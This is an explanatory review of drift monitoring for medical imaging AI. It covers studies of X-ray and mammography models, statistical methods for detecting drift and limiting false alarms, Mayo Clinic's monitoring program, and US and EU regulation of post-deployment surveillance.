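- **October to December 2019:** 14,936 images as the reference window, a period for which the model's accuracy is known.
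- **January 2020 to June 2021:** 78,181 images to test the monitor.

Each day, MMC+ compares the reference window with the latest 30 days of scans. A shorter window would react faster but give noisier results. The comparison uses three kinds of data:

- **Metadata:** 17 items recorded with each exam, including the scanner model, the view, the exposure, the patient's age and the location in the hospital.
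- **Image appearance:** 1,024 numbers that MedImageInsight, a foundation model for medical images, computes from each X-ray.
- **Model outputs:** the monitored model's nine probabilities.

MMC+ revises an earlier monitor, which Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) tested in *CheXstray* on 11,509 X-rays taken at a Spanish hospital in 2014. Some experiments added simulated drift. They found that the monitor's score agreed well with the monitored model's AUROC. However, the labelling began to change in early 2014, from software that read the reports to radiologists working by hand, so some of the change in measured accuracy could have come from the labels.

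| | CheXstray | MMC+ |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, such as scanner model | Chi-squared test | Hellinger distance |
| Numbers, such as age | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one variable at a time | Wasserstein distance, which can take several variables together |
| Image appearance | 128 numbers from an autoencoder trained on chest X-rays | 1,024 numbers from a foundation model, with no local training |
| Months with few scans | Resamples the scans up to a fixed number | Shows wider uncertainty bounds |

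A later version of *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* links to public code, so other hospitals can try the method on their own scans.

### How far apart are two months?

For categories, the **Hellinger distance** compares the share of scans in each category k:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√pₖ − √qₖ)²).

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no category in common. Suppose a hospital used scanners A and B in the reference window and has since bought scanner C.

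| Scanner | Reference share p | Recent share q | (√p − √q)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 0.005 |
| B | 40% | 30% | 0.007 |
| C | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |

The last column adds up to 0.212. Half of that is 0.106, and its square root is about 0.33.

The chi-squared test can't handle this case without a correction, which matters because hospitals buy new scanners fairly often. The test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the categories, and the expected number of scans from C is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

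Nearly all of the 0.33 comes from scanner C. If 20% of scans had moved from A to B instead, the distance would be only 0.14. The larger value makes sense for a safety monitor, because nobody has measured the AI's accuracy on C.

The chi-squared statistic also grows with the number of scans. If A's share falls from 60% to 55% and B's rises to 45%, the statistic is 1.0 for 100 scans, well below the usual cutoff of 3.84, but 104 for 10,000 scans. The Hellinger distance is 0.036 in both cases, so it can't make a change look bigger just because a month has more scans.

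For numbers, MMC+ uses the **Wasserstein distance**, the least average movement needed to turn one set of values into the other. If three reference patients are 50, 60 and 70 years old and three recent ones are 55, 60 and 80, the pairing with the least total movement shifts the ages by 5, 0 and 10 years. The distance is the average of these shifts, 5 years.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ignores how far values move. If every X-ray in the reference window used 120 kilovolts and every recent one used 120.1, the test's statistic is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 kilovolts, which better reflects how little has changed.

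### Uncertainty bounds and weights

Two random samples from the same month will differ a little. MMC+ estimates this chance difference and subtracts it:

1. It draws two random samples, U and V, from the reference window, each with as many scans as the recent window W.
2. It computes the distance between U and W, then subtracts the distance between U and V.
3. It repeats this 20 times and reports the average, with the lowest and highest values as bounds.

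When few patients have X-rays, the samples are small and the bounds widen. The gap between the lowest and highest values also tends to grow with the number of repeats, so the bounds aren't a confidence interval.

The monitor then combines the distances:

MMC+ = Σ α × (distance − usual distance) / usual spread,

where the usual values come from 30-day windows inside the reference period and α is a weight for each item. If the scanner distance is 7 standard deviations above its usual level and has a weight of 0.5, it adds 3.5 to the score.

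Each item's weight is the absolute value of the correlation between its distance and the model's AUROC across those reference windows, so an item that changed when AUROC rose counts as much as one that changed when AUROC fell. The weights are also estimated from little data, because three months contain about 60 overlapping 30-day windows but only three that don't overlap.

### The Boston results

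MMC+ was steady for the first two months of 2020 and rose steeply in mid-March, shortly after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on March 10. It stayed high until the study ended in June 2021. All three kinds of data shifted. Portable X-rays, for example, increased from 28% of images in the reference window to 51% in the test period.

Changes in accuracy differed by finding. AUROC for cardiomegaly fell and stayed low, while AUROC for lung opacity improved from May 2020. For several other findings, AUROC both rose and fell. This table shows the share of windows in which a finding's AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

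| Finding | MMC+ below 10 | MMC+ at 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |
| Pleural effusion | 100% | 88.5% |
| Edema | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 90.7% | 38.5% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Cardiomegaly | 71.1% | 4.9% |

Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high score is a sensitive but not specific sign that performance has shifted. For example, the same flag was correct for cardiomegaly but a false alarm for lung opacity, where the model's performance had improved.

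The claim about sensitivity is weaker. Cardiomegaly was already outside its normal range in 29% of the windows with a low score. The cutoff of 10 also appears to come from the same data, and almost all the high scores follow a single event. Anything else that changed in March 2020 and stayed changed would show a similar association, so the long series of daily windows provides less evidence than it appears to.

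The metadata did suggest a possible explanation for the fall in cardiomegaly performance. From about June 2020, the share of X-rays taken from front to back, a view that makes the heart look larger, rose from under 20% to over 40%. This probably isn't the whole cause, since accuracy first changed in mid-March, according to the paper. Still, a hospital could investigate the change in view, which it couldn't identify from a single score.

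Monitoring each part of the hospital separately also revealed differences between them. The emergency room showed the same steep rise as the hospital as a whole. In an outpatient operating room, the bounds widened as scans became scarce. The scans then stopped for 50 days and resumed without lasting drift.

Once a hospital has checked the model and fixed any problems, it can use recent scans as the new reference. Merkow and colleagues show that this returns the score to its normal range, and write that it restores "model stability". But a new reference changes only the monitor, so if the hospital skipped the check, the alarm would stop while the model would still be bad at finding enlarged hearts.

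### The same pandemic near Toronto

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. They monitored a classifier for 14 findings with three detectors:

- **Images:** an autoencoder reduces each X-ray to 512 numbers.
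- **Outputs:** the detector uses the classifier's 14 probabilities.
- **Images and outputs:** the detector joins both sets of numbers.

Each detector compares an older set of X-rays with a newer one using a test called maximum mean discrepancy. The test measures how different the two sets are, then randomly shuffles the X-rays between them many times and measures the difference after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the original one, and the detector signals drift if the p-value is below 0.05.

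The combined detector detected the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The chart of the pandemic covers only this detector, so it doesn't show whether the images or the outputs alone would have been enough. The classifier's average AUROC barely changed.

Performance on individual findings can change while the average stays stable. If AUROC for one of 14 findings falls by 0.10, the average falls by only 0.007. In Boston, cardiomegaly and lung opacity moved in opposite directions, so averaging them would partly cancel the changes. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients from two of the group's hospitals, the average measures changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings changed more.

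They also tested how large a change must be for the detectors to detect it, by mixing extra patients of one type into a set of 4,000 X-rays. The combined detector detected added patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up 5% of the set, but detected added inpatients or patients over 65 only at about 30%. The team couldn't explain the difference. Rarity alone doesn't account for it, because added inpatients were easier to detect than added outpatients, even though inpatients were the most common type of patient. A hospital therefore can't assume that its monitor works equally well for all groups of patients.

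The combined detector needed a large sample to detect a rise in the share of men. With 4,000 X-rays, it detected added male patients once they made up 40% of the set, which means a rise to 70% men if half of the patients are normally men. With 500 X-rays, it never came close to the threshold. The pandemic comparison also used sets of 500, so Covid-19 must have changed the X-rays far more than a shift in the share of men does. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

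Kore and colleagues argue that drift is worth detecting even if measured accuracy stays the same, because the audit sample can become outdated. Suppose an AI gives a false alarm for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month to match its patients. It measures a false-alarm rate of 9.2%. If the patients become 90% women, the true rate is 18.8%, but the old sampling plan still gives 9.2%. If a drift detector flagged the new patient mix, the hospital would know to change the plan.

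Merkow and colleagues point out a weakness of p-values, which is that a tiny difference becomes statistically significant with enough scans. They ran this type of test on the Boston X-rays and got a volatile line that was hard to interpret, which is one reason they prefer distances.

### When the scans change but the answers don't

A drift alarm can be false because the difference it detected arose by chance, or because the scans really have changed but the model works as well as before. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, designed an experiment that separates these cases.

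The study used two public chest X-ray classifiers and two monitors. One monitor tracks 64 numbers condensed from the 1,024 features that the classifier computes just before its final step. The other tracks the classifier's raw scores for five findings. Both compare 200 reference X-rays with 200 new ones.

The key test uses a change designed to be harmless. The last step of each classifier multiplies the features h by a table of weights W and adds constants b, so the scores are Wh + b. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, adding it to the features leaves every score the same. Such changes lie in the classifier's null space. Adding (4, −4) to an image had the same effect in the two-pixel example, where it left the scanner's reading unchanged.

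Badea and colleagues made six such changes, in three sizes for each of the two classifiers. None altered any of the classifier's 18 outputs by more than a rounding error. The feature monitor raised an alarm for all six, and the score monitor raised none. The harmless changes also shifted the features by amounts within the range that ordinary image distortions produced.

Next, they distorted the X-rays in ten ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changed brightness, at three strengths each. With two classifiers, that makes 60 tests.

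| Test | Feature monitor | Score monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 alarms in 60 | 3 alarms in 60 |
| Harmless change to the features | 6 in 6 | 0 in 6 |
| Distorted X-rays | 58 in 60 | 31 in 60 |

The top row shows alarms that occur by chance, at the expected rate of about 5%. A stricter threshold would reduce these, but it can't reliably prevent the alarms in the middle row, which come from a real but harmless shift. Collecting more scans makes those alarms more likely, because the test becomes better at detecting the shift.

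In a typical distorted set, about 87% of the change in the features had no effect on the five scores. A feature monitor can therefore detect a lot of change that the final step discards, though this doesn't prove that the monitor's alarms were irrelevant.

Whether it is better to watch the scores depends on what a hospital means by harm. Badea and colleagues tested how well each signal predicted the damage from a kind of distortion it hadn't been fitted to. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for present, 0 for absent). The average shift in the output probabilities predicted the change in Brier score with an error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for guessing the average change. The feature signals did no better than that guess.

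The order reversed for losses in AUROC, where a feature signal did best and the average shift in probabilities did worse than guessing. This makes sense because a uniform rise in all probabilities can make the Brier score much worse without changing how patients rank. The probability signal also has an advantage in predicting the Brier score, since both are computed from the same probabilities.

The two classifiers were weak, with average AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714 on these images, below the minimum of 0.75 that the team had set in advance. The researchers kept them anyway and disclosed the decision. They then repeated the experiment with two newer networks that scored 0.765 and 0.772, and the harmless changes again triggered only the feature monitor. When the researchers deliberately shifted these networks' scores, the feature monitor missed all six changes and the score monitor detected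 the four larger ones. Feature monitoring can therefore miss changes that affect the outputs, so it is not simply a more cautious version of score monitoring.

The distortions were artificial, so alarm rates in a hospital may differ from the 97% and 52% found here. The experiment still gives staff a reason to check whether the features, outputs or metadata changed when a combined score like MMC+ rises. If only the features shifted, staff should look at the scanners and image processing, but if the outputs shifted, they should check the AI's answers soon.

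### A mammography upgrade that tripled recalls

A software upgrade on breast X-ray machines in Scotland caused an easily visible shift in an AI's outputs. Researchers ran a commercial AI called Mia on 55,916 past screening exams from 2016 to 2019. Mia scores each exam and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score is above a threshold. With the vendor's original threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% recalled by the screening service.

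The vendor then calculated a local threshold, which revealed a sudden jump in recalls on a different date for each of four machines. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The AI's software had not changed. The human reader's rates stayed in roughly the same range, so a sudden increase in cancer can't explain the jump, and the different dates make a seasonal cause unlikely. With a separate threshold for each version, the AI recalled 13.0% of women in the test group and would have found 277 of the 303 cancers detected at screening.

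A monitor that only counted recalls would have detected this quickly. At the normal rate of 11%, 100 exams produce about 11 recalls, give or take 3. After the upgrade, 100 exams would produce roughly 30. Counting recalls requires no reference standard, but it can't show whether the extra recalls are cancers.

MMC+ could have missed the cause, because its 17 metadata items include the scanner's model but not its software version. The image features or outputs would probably have shifted, but staff checking the metadata would have found the same four machines as before. A hospital that uses this kind of monitor should add the software version to the metadata.

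Machine settings vary widely. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, the majority of those used in the UK's breast screening program. Software versions, image processing and dose levels differed between machines, and software also changed over time. The audit didn't measure how much any of this affects AI.

Google's mammography AI had a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it on 9,266 exams as they came in, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold on 2016 data, but the exams were from 2023. In about the first two weeks, the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team raised the threshold, the AI's rates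 fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The AI still ranked exams as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, so the problem lay in the threshold. A fall in sensitivity would have been much harder to notice, because only 73 of the 9,266 women, or about 8 in every 1,000, had a cancer detected at screening. If an AI finds 90% of these cancers, it misses fewer than one per 1,000 exams, and a doubling of that number could easily be mistaken for chance. Kelly and colleagues found large swings from week to week and warn that these make drift hard to detect.

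### Several hospitals, one monitor or many

When one AI serves several hospitals, pooling their data can hide a local problem. Suppose four equally busy hospitals each have a positive rate of 10%, and a new scanner raises one hospital's rate to 30%. The pooled rate rises only to 15%. If another hospital's rate falls at the same time, the pooled rate may hardly change.

Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, gave each site its own monitor. These "agents" are small programs that run a statistical test on each batch of the AI's outputs, not language models. The AI in question predicts from breast MRI whether chemotherapy will clear a tumor. The team simulated drift in its outputs and compared one pooled monitor with separate ones that used different references:

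| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, pooled data | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| One per site, shared reference | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| One per site, own reference | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| One per site, adaptive reference | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

A shared reference raised many false alarms, presumably because a site whose patients have always differed from the average can appear to have drifted. The site's own past data is the better reference, but a hospital that has just installed the AI has none. The adaptive version starts from the shared reference and gradually blends in the site's data while no drift is evident. But it may also absorb a slow decline and treat it as normal.

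Using separate monitors makes a false alarm more likely, which the F1 score doesn't show. At a specificity of 0.86, each monitor has a 14% chance of a false alarm per batch. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the four raises a false alarm is 44%, compared with 7% for the pooled monitor. These numbers are also uncertain, because two of the four sites had reference sets of only 11 and 14 patients.

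The severity score, the share of sites that detect drift at the same time, is a useful addition. If only one site in four detects drift, staff could start by looking for a local cause such as a scanner upgrade. If all four do, the cause is more likely to be a new version of the AI or a pandemic.

Hospitals often can't send patient images to a central monitor. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a platform that processes scans inside each hospital and shares only summaries. The platform comes from the London company Newton's Tree, where some of the researchers work. They ran two commercial chest X-ray products on 898 old X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at another.

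FAMOS monitors the images, the AI's outputs and how often readers accept the AI's answer. At the first trust, it flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artifacts. The method sets its threshold so that nearly 10% of the X-rays exceed it, so this count is a poor measure of image quality at the trust. The study didn't check whether the AI made more mistakes on the flagged X-rays.

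FAMOS monitors the outputs with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart that accounts for age and sex. A positive result raises the sum more if that finding is rare in patients of the same age and sex, so a run of elderly patients doesn't look like drift. The sum crossed a limit for four findings, including mediastinal mass (a growth between the lungs), which one product began to report more often.

Those four signals may all be due to chance. Luis and colleagues used a separate chart for each product, finding and direction of change, and set each chart to have about a 5% risk of a false alarm over the study. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts and about four false alarms even if nothing had changed. They acknowledge that they did not correct for this.

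Readers at the second trust accepted the AI's answers more often over time, rising from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions according to the fitted trend. They may have become too trusting or learned when the AI is right. The study can't show which, because it had no reference standard.

The platform kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the team tried to extract the second trust's data after that period had ended. The image and output results therefore cover only one of the two trusts. A hospital that wants to investigate an alarm months later needs to save the data before it expires.

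### Looking again every week

Each test for drift is another chance for a false alarm. A monitor that tests once a week at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), if the weeks are independent. Forty such monitors would produce about 104 false alarms a year. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing, so a hospital that used their method unchanged would face this problem.

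*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitors should have a stated and provable error rate. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the planned tests, but continuous monitoring has no last test. Dolin and colleagues point to **anytime-valid** methods instead, whose guarantee holds however often somebody looks. A simple version works as follows. Suppose an AI normally calls 10% of scans positive and the hospital wants to know if the rate has doubled. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each scan:

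- After a positive result, it multiplies the score by 0.20/0.10 = 2.
- After a negative result, it multiplies the score by 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89.

If the rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. A theorem caps the chance of the score ever reaching 20 at 1 in 20, even if the hospital checks after every scan for years. If the rate doubles at the start, the score typically reaches 20 after about 70 scans.

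The guarantee makes later changes slower to detect. Although the average multiplier is 1, the typical score shrinks while nothing changes, because most results are negative. After 200 unchanged scans it is usually below 0.001, and a doubling would then take about 230 scans to detect. A CUSUM chart avoids this by keeping the score at or above its starting value, but it loses the lifetime guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm.

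Running many monitors requires a further correction. Dolin and colleagues mention a procedure called e-BH, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. With 40 monitors and a limit of 5%, a monitor must reach a score of 800 to raise an alarm alone. If four raise alarms together, each must reach only 200. Once the rate has doubled, the score grows exponentially, so reaching 800 takes about 150 scans, only about twice as many as reaching 20.

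None of these corrections prevents alarms on harmless shifts. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a separate test for performance, which raises an alarm only if accuracy has fallen by more than the hospital will accept. They also suggest testing whether errors have become concentrated in one group of patients, since this may not show up in average accuracy.

The performance test needs reference answers, which limits how quickly it can detect a decline. A hospital needs about 70 patients with a bleed to have an 80% chance of noticing that a bleed detector's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. At 5% prevalence, that means about 1,400 head CTs with reliable labels. A drift alarm can help the hospital decide when to run the test, but it shouldn't be the only trigger, because the relation between image and diagnosis can change while the scans and the AI's outputs stay the same.

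## Seventeen algorithms at Mayo Clinic: what monitoring found in daily practice

Tests for drift or lost accuracy can need hundreds of scans, and some also need reference answers. A hospital can catch a more basic kind of failure just by counting how often each algorithm runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring program at Mayo Clinic that relies heavily on such counts.

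Mayo's radiology AI team, formed in 2019, has put 17 of its own algorithms into practice. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline or measure organs and vessels, or process images, for example by removing noise. One algorithm, which measures body composition on CT, accounts for about 8,200 of the weekly runs, while three others run only three or four times a week.

The team started monitoring in earnest in the spring of 2024. Before that, radiologists often noticed missing results themselves, and their reports had to wait.

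### Daily alerts, weekly charts and yearly reviews

Each series of images carries DICOM tags, labels that describe how and where the scanner made it. Mayo's routing software uses these tags to choose which algorithms should receive the series. It then tracks each run and sends the result to the image archive. The team monitors the routing, the runs and what reviewers do with the results.

| How often | What Mayo checks | Who acts |
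|---|---|---|
| Daily | Crashes, high memory use, error tickets from staff | IT staff |
| Weekly | Number of runs, failures, scan settings, patient characteristics | The AI team; managers and the person who proposed the algorithm also see dashboards |
| Yearly | All of this plus feedback from users | The AI team, in a review that Mayo's radiology AI committee requires |

IT staff investigate the cause of each ticket and tell the sender when they have solved the problem. The weekly checks include control charts, with limits for the run counts based on earlier years. The team also gets an alert when a value appears for the first time, such as a new scanner model.

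It is harder to measure how often people use the results. An algorithm can run on a scan without anyone opening its output, so run counts are too high. For four algorithms, radiologists review the output in a viewer called ROCKET, where they accept it, reject it or send it back for correction. They can also read a result without clicking, so counts of these actions are too low. Imaging specialists check and correct the output of four more algorithms. For the other nine, somebody reviews the output, but Mayo doesn't formally record the verdict.

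### Two run counts that fell to zero

One of Mayo's algorithms traces nerve fibers on brain MRI and normally runs about 29 times a week. Another outlines the prostate on CT for radiotherapy planning and runs about 32 times. Both counts dropped to zero at different times, and the team noticed the drops in a weekly email and on the control charts.

The nerve-fiber algorithm was not receiving any series with the expected description. The team asked the MRI technologists and learned that they had changed the description, so the routing rules no longer matched it. IT staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team had updated the rules.

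The prostate series still had the right description, but a change in the technical architecture had made routing impossible. The team learned that another model was already in use for the same task, so it retired the old model instead of repairing the route.

Monitors that check outputs would have missed both failures because there were no outputs to check. A single count of runs across the whole hospital would also have missed them, since 29 runs are 0.3% of Mayo's weekly total.

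Counting works less well for rarely used algorithms. If scans arrive at random at an average of λ a week, the chance of a week with none is e^(−λ). At 29 a week, that chance is practically zero, so an empty week almost certainly means a fault. At three a week it is 5%, and at four it is 1.8%. Mayo's three least-used algorithms would have four or five empty weeks a year between them with nothing wrong. Counting over four weeks would cut the chance of an empty period for the least-used one to about 1 in 160,000, but a fault could then go unnoticed for a month.

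Partial losses are also hard to see. With an average of 29 runs and limits set three standard deviations from it, the lower limit is about 13. If one scanner's series stopped arriving and the count fell by a third, most weekly counts would stay within the limits.

### A user with the wrong results

Another chart showed a sudden jump in ROCKET clicks on the body composition results. The jump came from one new user, who wanted the output of an algorithm that measures kidney stones. The viewer listed both sets of results, and the user had mistakenly clicked on both.

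A click in ROCKET can send information to the patient's record, so the team explained that users should act only on the results they need, and improved its training material. Cook and colleagues don't report whether any unwanted measurement reached a record. The algorithm had worked correctly, so an accuracy test would have found no problem. The mistake showed up on the chart because the user made it many times in a short period. It would probably have gone unnoticed if the user had made it once a week.

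### Vessel outlines that failed on new CT scanners

The most time-consuming problem involved an algorithm that outlines the carotid arteries and the Circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. Imaging specialists correct its outlines and turn them into 3D pictures. The median turnaround was 19 minutes when they started from an AI outline and 44 minutes when the algorithm crashed and they had to draw the vessels from scratch.

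The specialists reported many of these crashes in tickets, but each case looked different and nobody could see a pattern. The monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% because averaging over a long period smooths out recent rises along with noise.

The team found the cause in the 2024 annual review, when it could look at all the failures together:

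1. Many of the failed scans came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which register X-ray photons one by one and can make finer images than older machines. The link with the scanner type was very strong statistically.
2. But the algorithm handled some scans from these machines without trouble, so the scanner alone couldn't be the cause.
3. The scans that failed tended to have large image matrices (more rows and columns of pixels) or very thin slices. The new scanners often produce such images.

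Increasing the resolution from 512 × 512 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels quadruples the data in each slice, and halving the slice thickness doubles the number of slices. Together, these changes give the algorithm eight times as much data for the same patient.

The team changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. This was less simple than blocking the new scanners altogether, but it still let through scans that the algorithm could process. A replacement model for the new scanners was in development.

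The new rules spare patients with large scans a long wait. The algorithm often ran for more than an hour on these scans before it failed, which is longer than the whole manual job takes. Specialists still have to draw the vessels by hand, so these patients don't get the 19-minute turnaround. The failure rate also falls because the large scans no longer reach the algorithm, which makes the service look better than it is. A hospital that applies such a rule should count the excluded scans as well as the crashes.

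### Crashes and wrong answers

Cook and colleagues separate technical failures from algorithmic ones. In a **technical failure**, the program produces no output, for instance because the computer runs out of memory. Software can log this and send an email. In an **algorithmic failure**, the program finishes normally but its output is useless, for instance because it measured the wrong region. The log records a success, so Mayo depends on a person to notice the error and send a ticket.

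For three outlining algorithms, Mayo also keeps the specialist's corrected outline. The team can compare it with the AI's outline using the Dice score and check whether errors correlate with particular scan settings. This measures accuracy without extra work, because specialists have to correct the outlines anyway.

Of the four problems above, two were routing faults, one was a user's mistake and one was a series of crashes. None involved an algorithm producing a complete but incorrect output. The published results aren't enough to determine whether Mayo's algorithms rarely make serious errors or its monitoring is much better at finding missing results than wrong ones.

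The paper also gives no sensitivity or false-alarm rate for the monitoring, and no data on whether patients did better. Its claim that automated monitoring finds problems earlier is plausible, since radiologists used to find them, but it gives no figure for how many days earlier.

### What other hospitals do

Most hospitals seem to do far less. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still at the trial stage. The most common method was comparing the AI's results with radiology reports by hand, much of it during the first evaluation of a product. Only one participant used language software to read the reports.

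The researchers picked people with experience or interest in radiology AI, and fewer than half of the 36 they approached took part. Radiologists in general may therefore have been monitoring even less. Practice may also have changed since 2024.

Participants complained most about a lack of time. One had done the work unpaid. Another had no advice on monitoring from the vendor and no way to send feedback, and wanted someone to define what counts as an "AI adverse event". Several doubted that a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI would help, because busy colleagues ignore it and those who click it tend to do so to report errors.

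A Canadian project shows both the value of such a button and its bias. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe open-source software that six institutions have installed to run imaging AI and record what clinicians think of it. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 638 results over 13 weeks, and 498 of the ratings (78%) were positive. The 140 negative ones gave these reasons:

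| Reason | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement about a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong series or wrong side | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

At least the missed findings and wrong sides wouldn't appear in a crash log. But the ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports, and clinicians looked at flagged or disputed cases more often than others. The 41 missed findings are 6.4% of the rated reports and about 1% of all reports, but neither is the true miss rate. A clinician who overlooks the same finding as the AI may rate the result positively.

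According to the platform's failure log, 92 of the 607 jobs (15%) for three models that read heart angiograms (X-ray videos of the coronary arteries) failed between June 6 and July 22, 2026. None of the 92 reached a model. The platform refused each job because the study, as it arrived, contained no series of the right type. Some of these refusals may have been correct, if the study never contained a diagnostic angiogram. Others could be routing faults like Mayo's, and the count alone doesn't separate the two.

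The platform does display a reason for every job that didn't run, so clinicians can tell a skipped scan from a normal one.

Kadoury and colleagues also found that the same model could give different results with different versions of PyTorch, the software library that runs it. They now ship each model with ten test exams, and a hospital checks that the model gives the expected results on them before using it. Any hospital could repeat a check like this after each software update. The check needs no new reference standard, but it can't detect a change in the hospital's own scans. Like the Mayo team, Kadoury and colleagues report no effect on patients' outcomes.

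### Who has to monitor

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and system stability, while the organizations that adopt a product check that it is safe in their workflow. Mayo does both because it built its algorithms. The vendor of a commercial product may never see the hospital's scans. Participants told Chow and colleagues that privacy rules can stop a hospital from sharing the data a vendor would need. A vendor might also never learn that technologists had renamed a series.

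Most of the radiologists thought vendors and hospitals should share the responsibility, and several put more of it on hospitals because hospitals owe patients a duty of care. US providers that receive federal money also can't discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, which gives them a legal reason to check whether an AI performs worse for some groups.

US device rules are aimed mainly at manufacturers and handle gradual loss of accuracy badly. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 adverse events linked to 823 AI devices in the FDA's database between 2010 and 2023. A slow loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so nobody can report it as one.

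For the past two years, the FDA has been collecting views on what else to expect. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The agency said the request set no expectations.

The first of two later developments is the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which describes several possible forms of monitoring, stricter for riskier devices (FDA, 2026). This paper isn't guidance either. It drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover both the product and the foundation model under it.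 The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. That trade would be risky if hospitals can't show how many failures their monitors catch, and Mayo's program, one of the few described in detail, has no such figure.

The second is a plan to finish guidance that the FDA published as a draft in January 2025. The draft covers managing AI devices over their whole life, including monitoring after sale. On October 2, 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made the final version a top priority for the next 12 months, up from a lower priority on an earlier FDA list.

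The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes in advance how it may change its AI and how it will test each change. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make changes under it without a new submission. The guidance is not binding.

EU rules are binding law. Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor a device after sale. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that Article 72 of the AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk AI systems, subject to transitional deadlines. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes that a manufacturer documented in advance don't require a new conformity assessment (the check a device must pass before sale). But Afdideh and colleagues point out that it is unclear which other changes are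 large enough to require one, and that the EU has no full equivalent of the American plans.

### AEGIS: deciding what follows an alarm

These rules do not specify what a manufacturer should do when a monitor raises an alarm. In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues, most of them at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, published a proposal for a system called AEGIS. Each time new data arrive, AEGIS assesses whether a retrained version of the model is fit for release and whether the version in use is still safe.

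For the first question, AEGIS tests the new version on a fixed set of cases and runs checks in order. The first check that fails determines the decision. The examples come from a test with a model that predicts sepsis in intensive care.

| Check on the new version | Decision if it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it above the safety floor? | Reject | Sensitivity of 0.428, with a floor of 0.65 |
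| Is it about as good as the original? | Clinical review | Sensitivity of 0.702, down from 0.723, with a tolerance of 0.015 |
| Do the new data resemble the old? | Conditional approval | Drift score of 0.412, with a limit of 0.30 |
| (all passed) | Approve | Sensitivity of about 0.75 and no drift |

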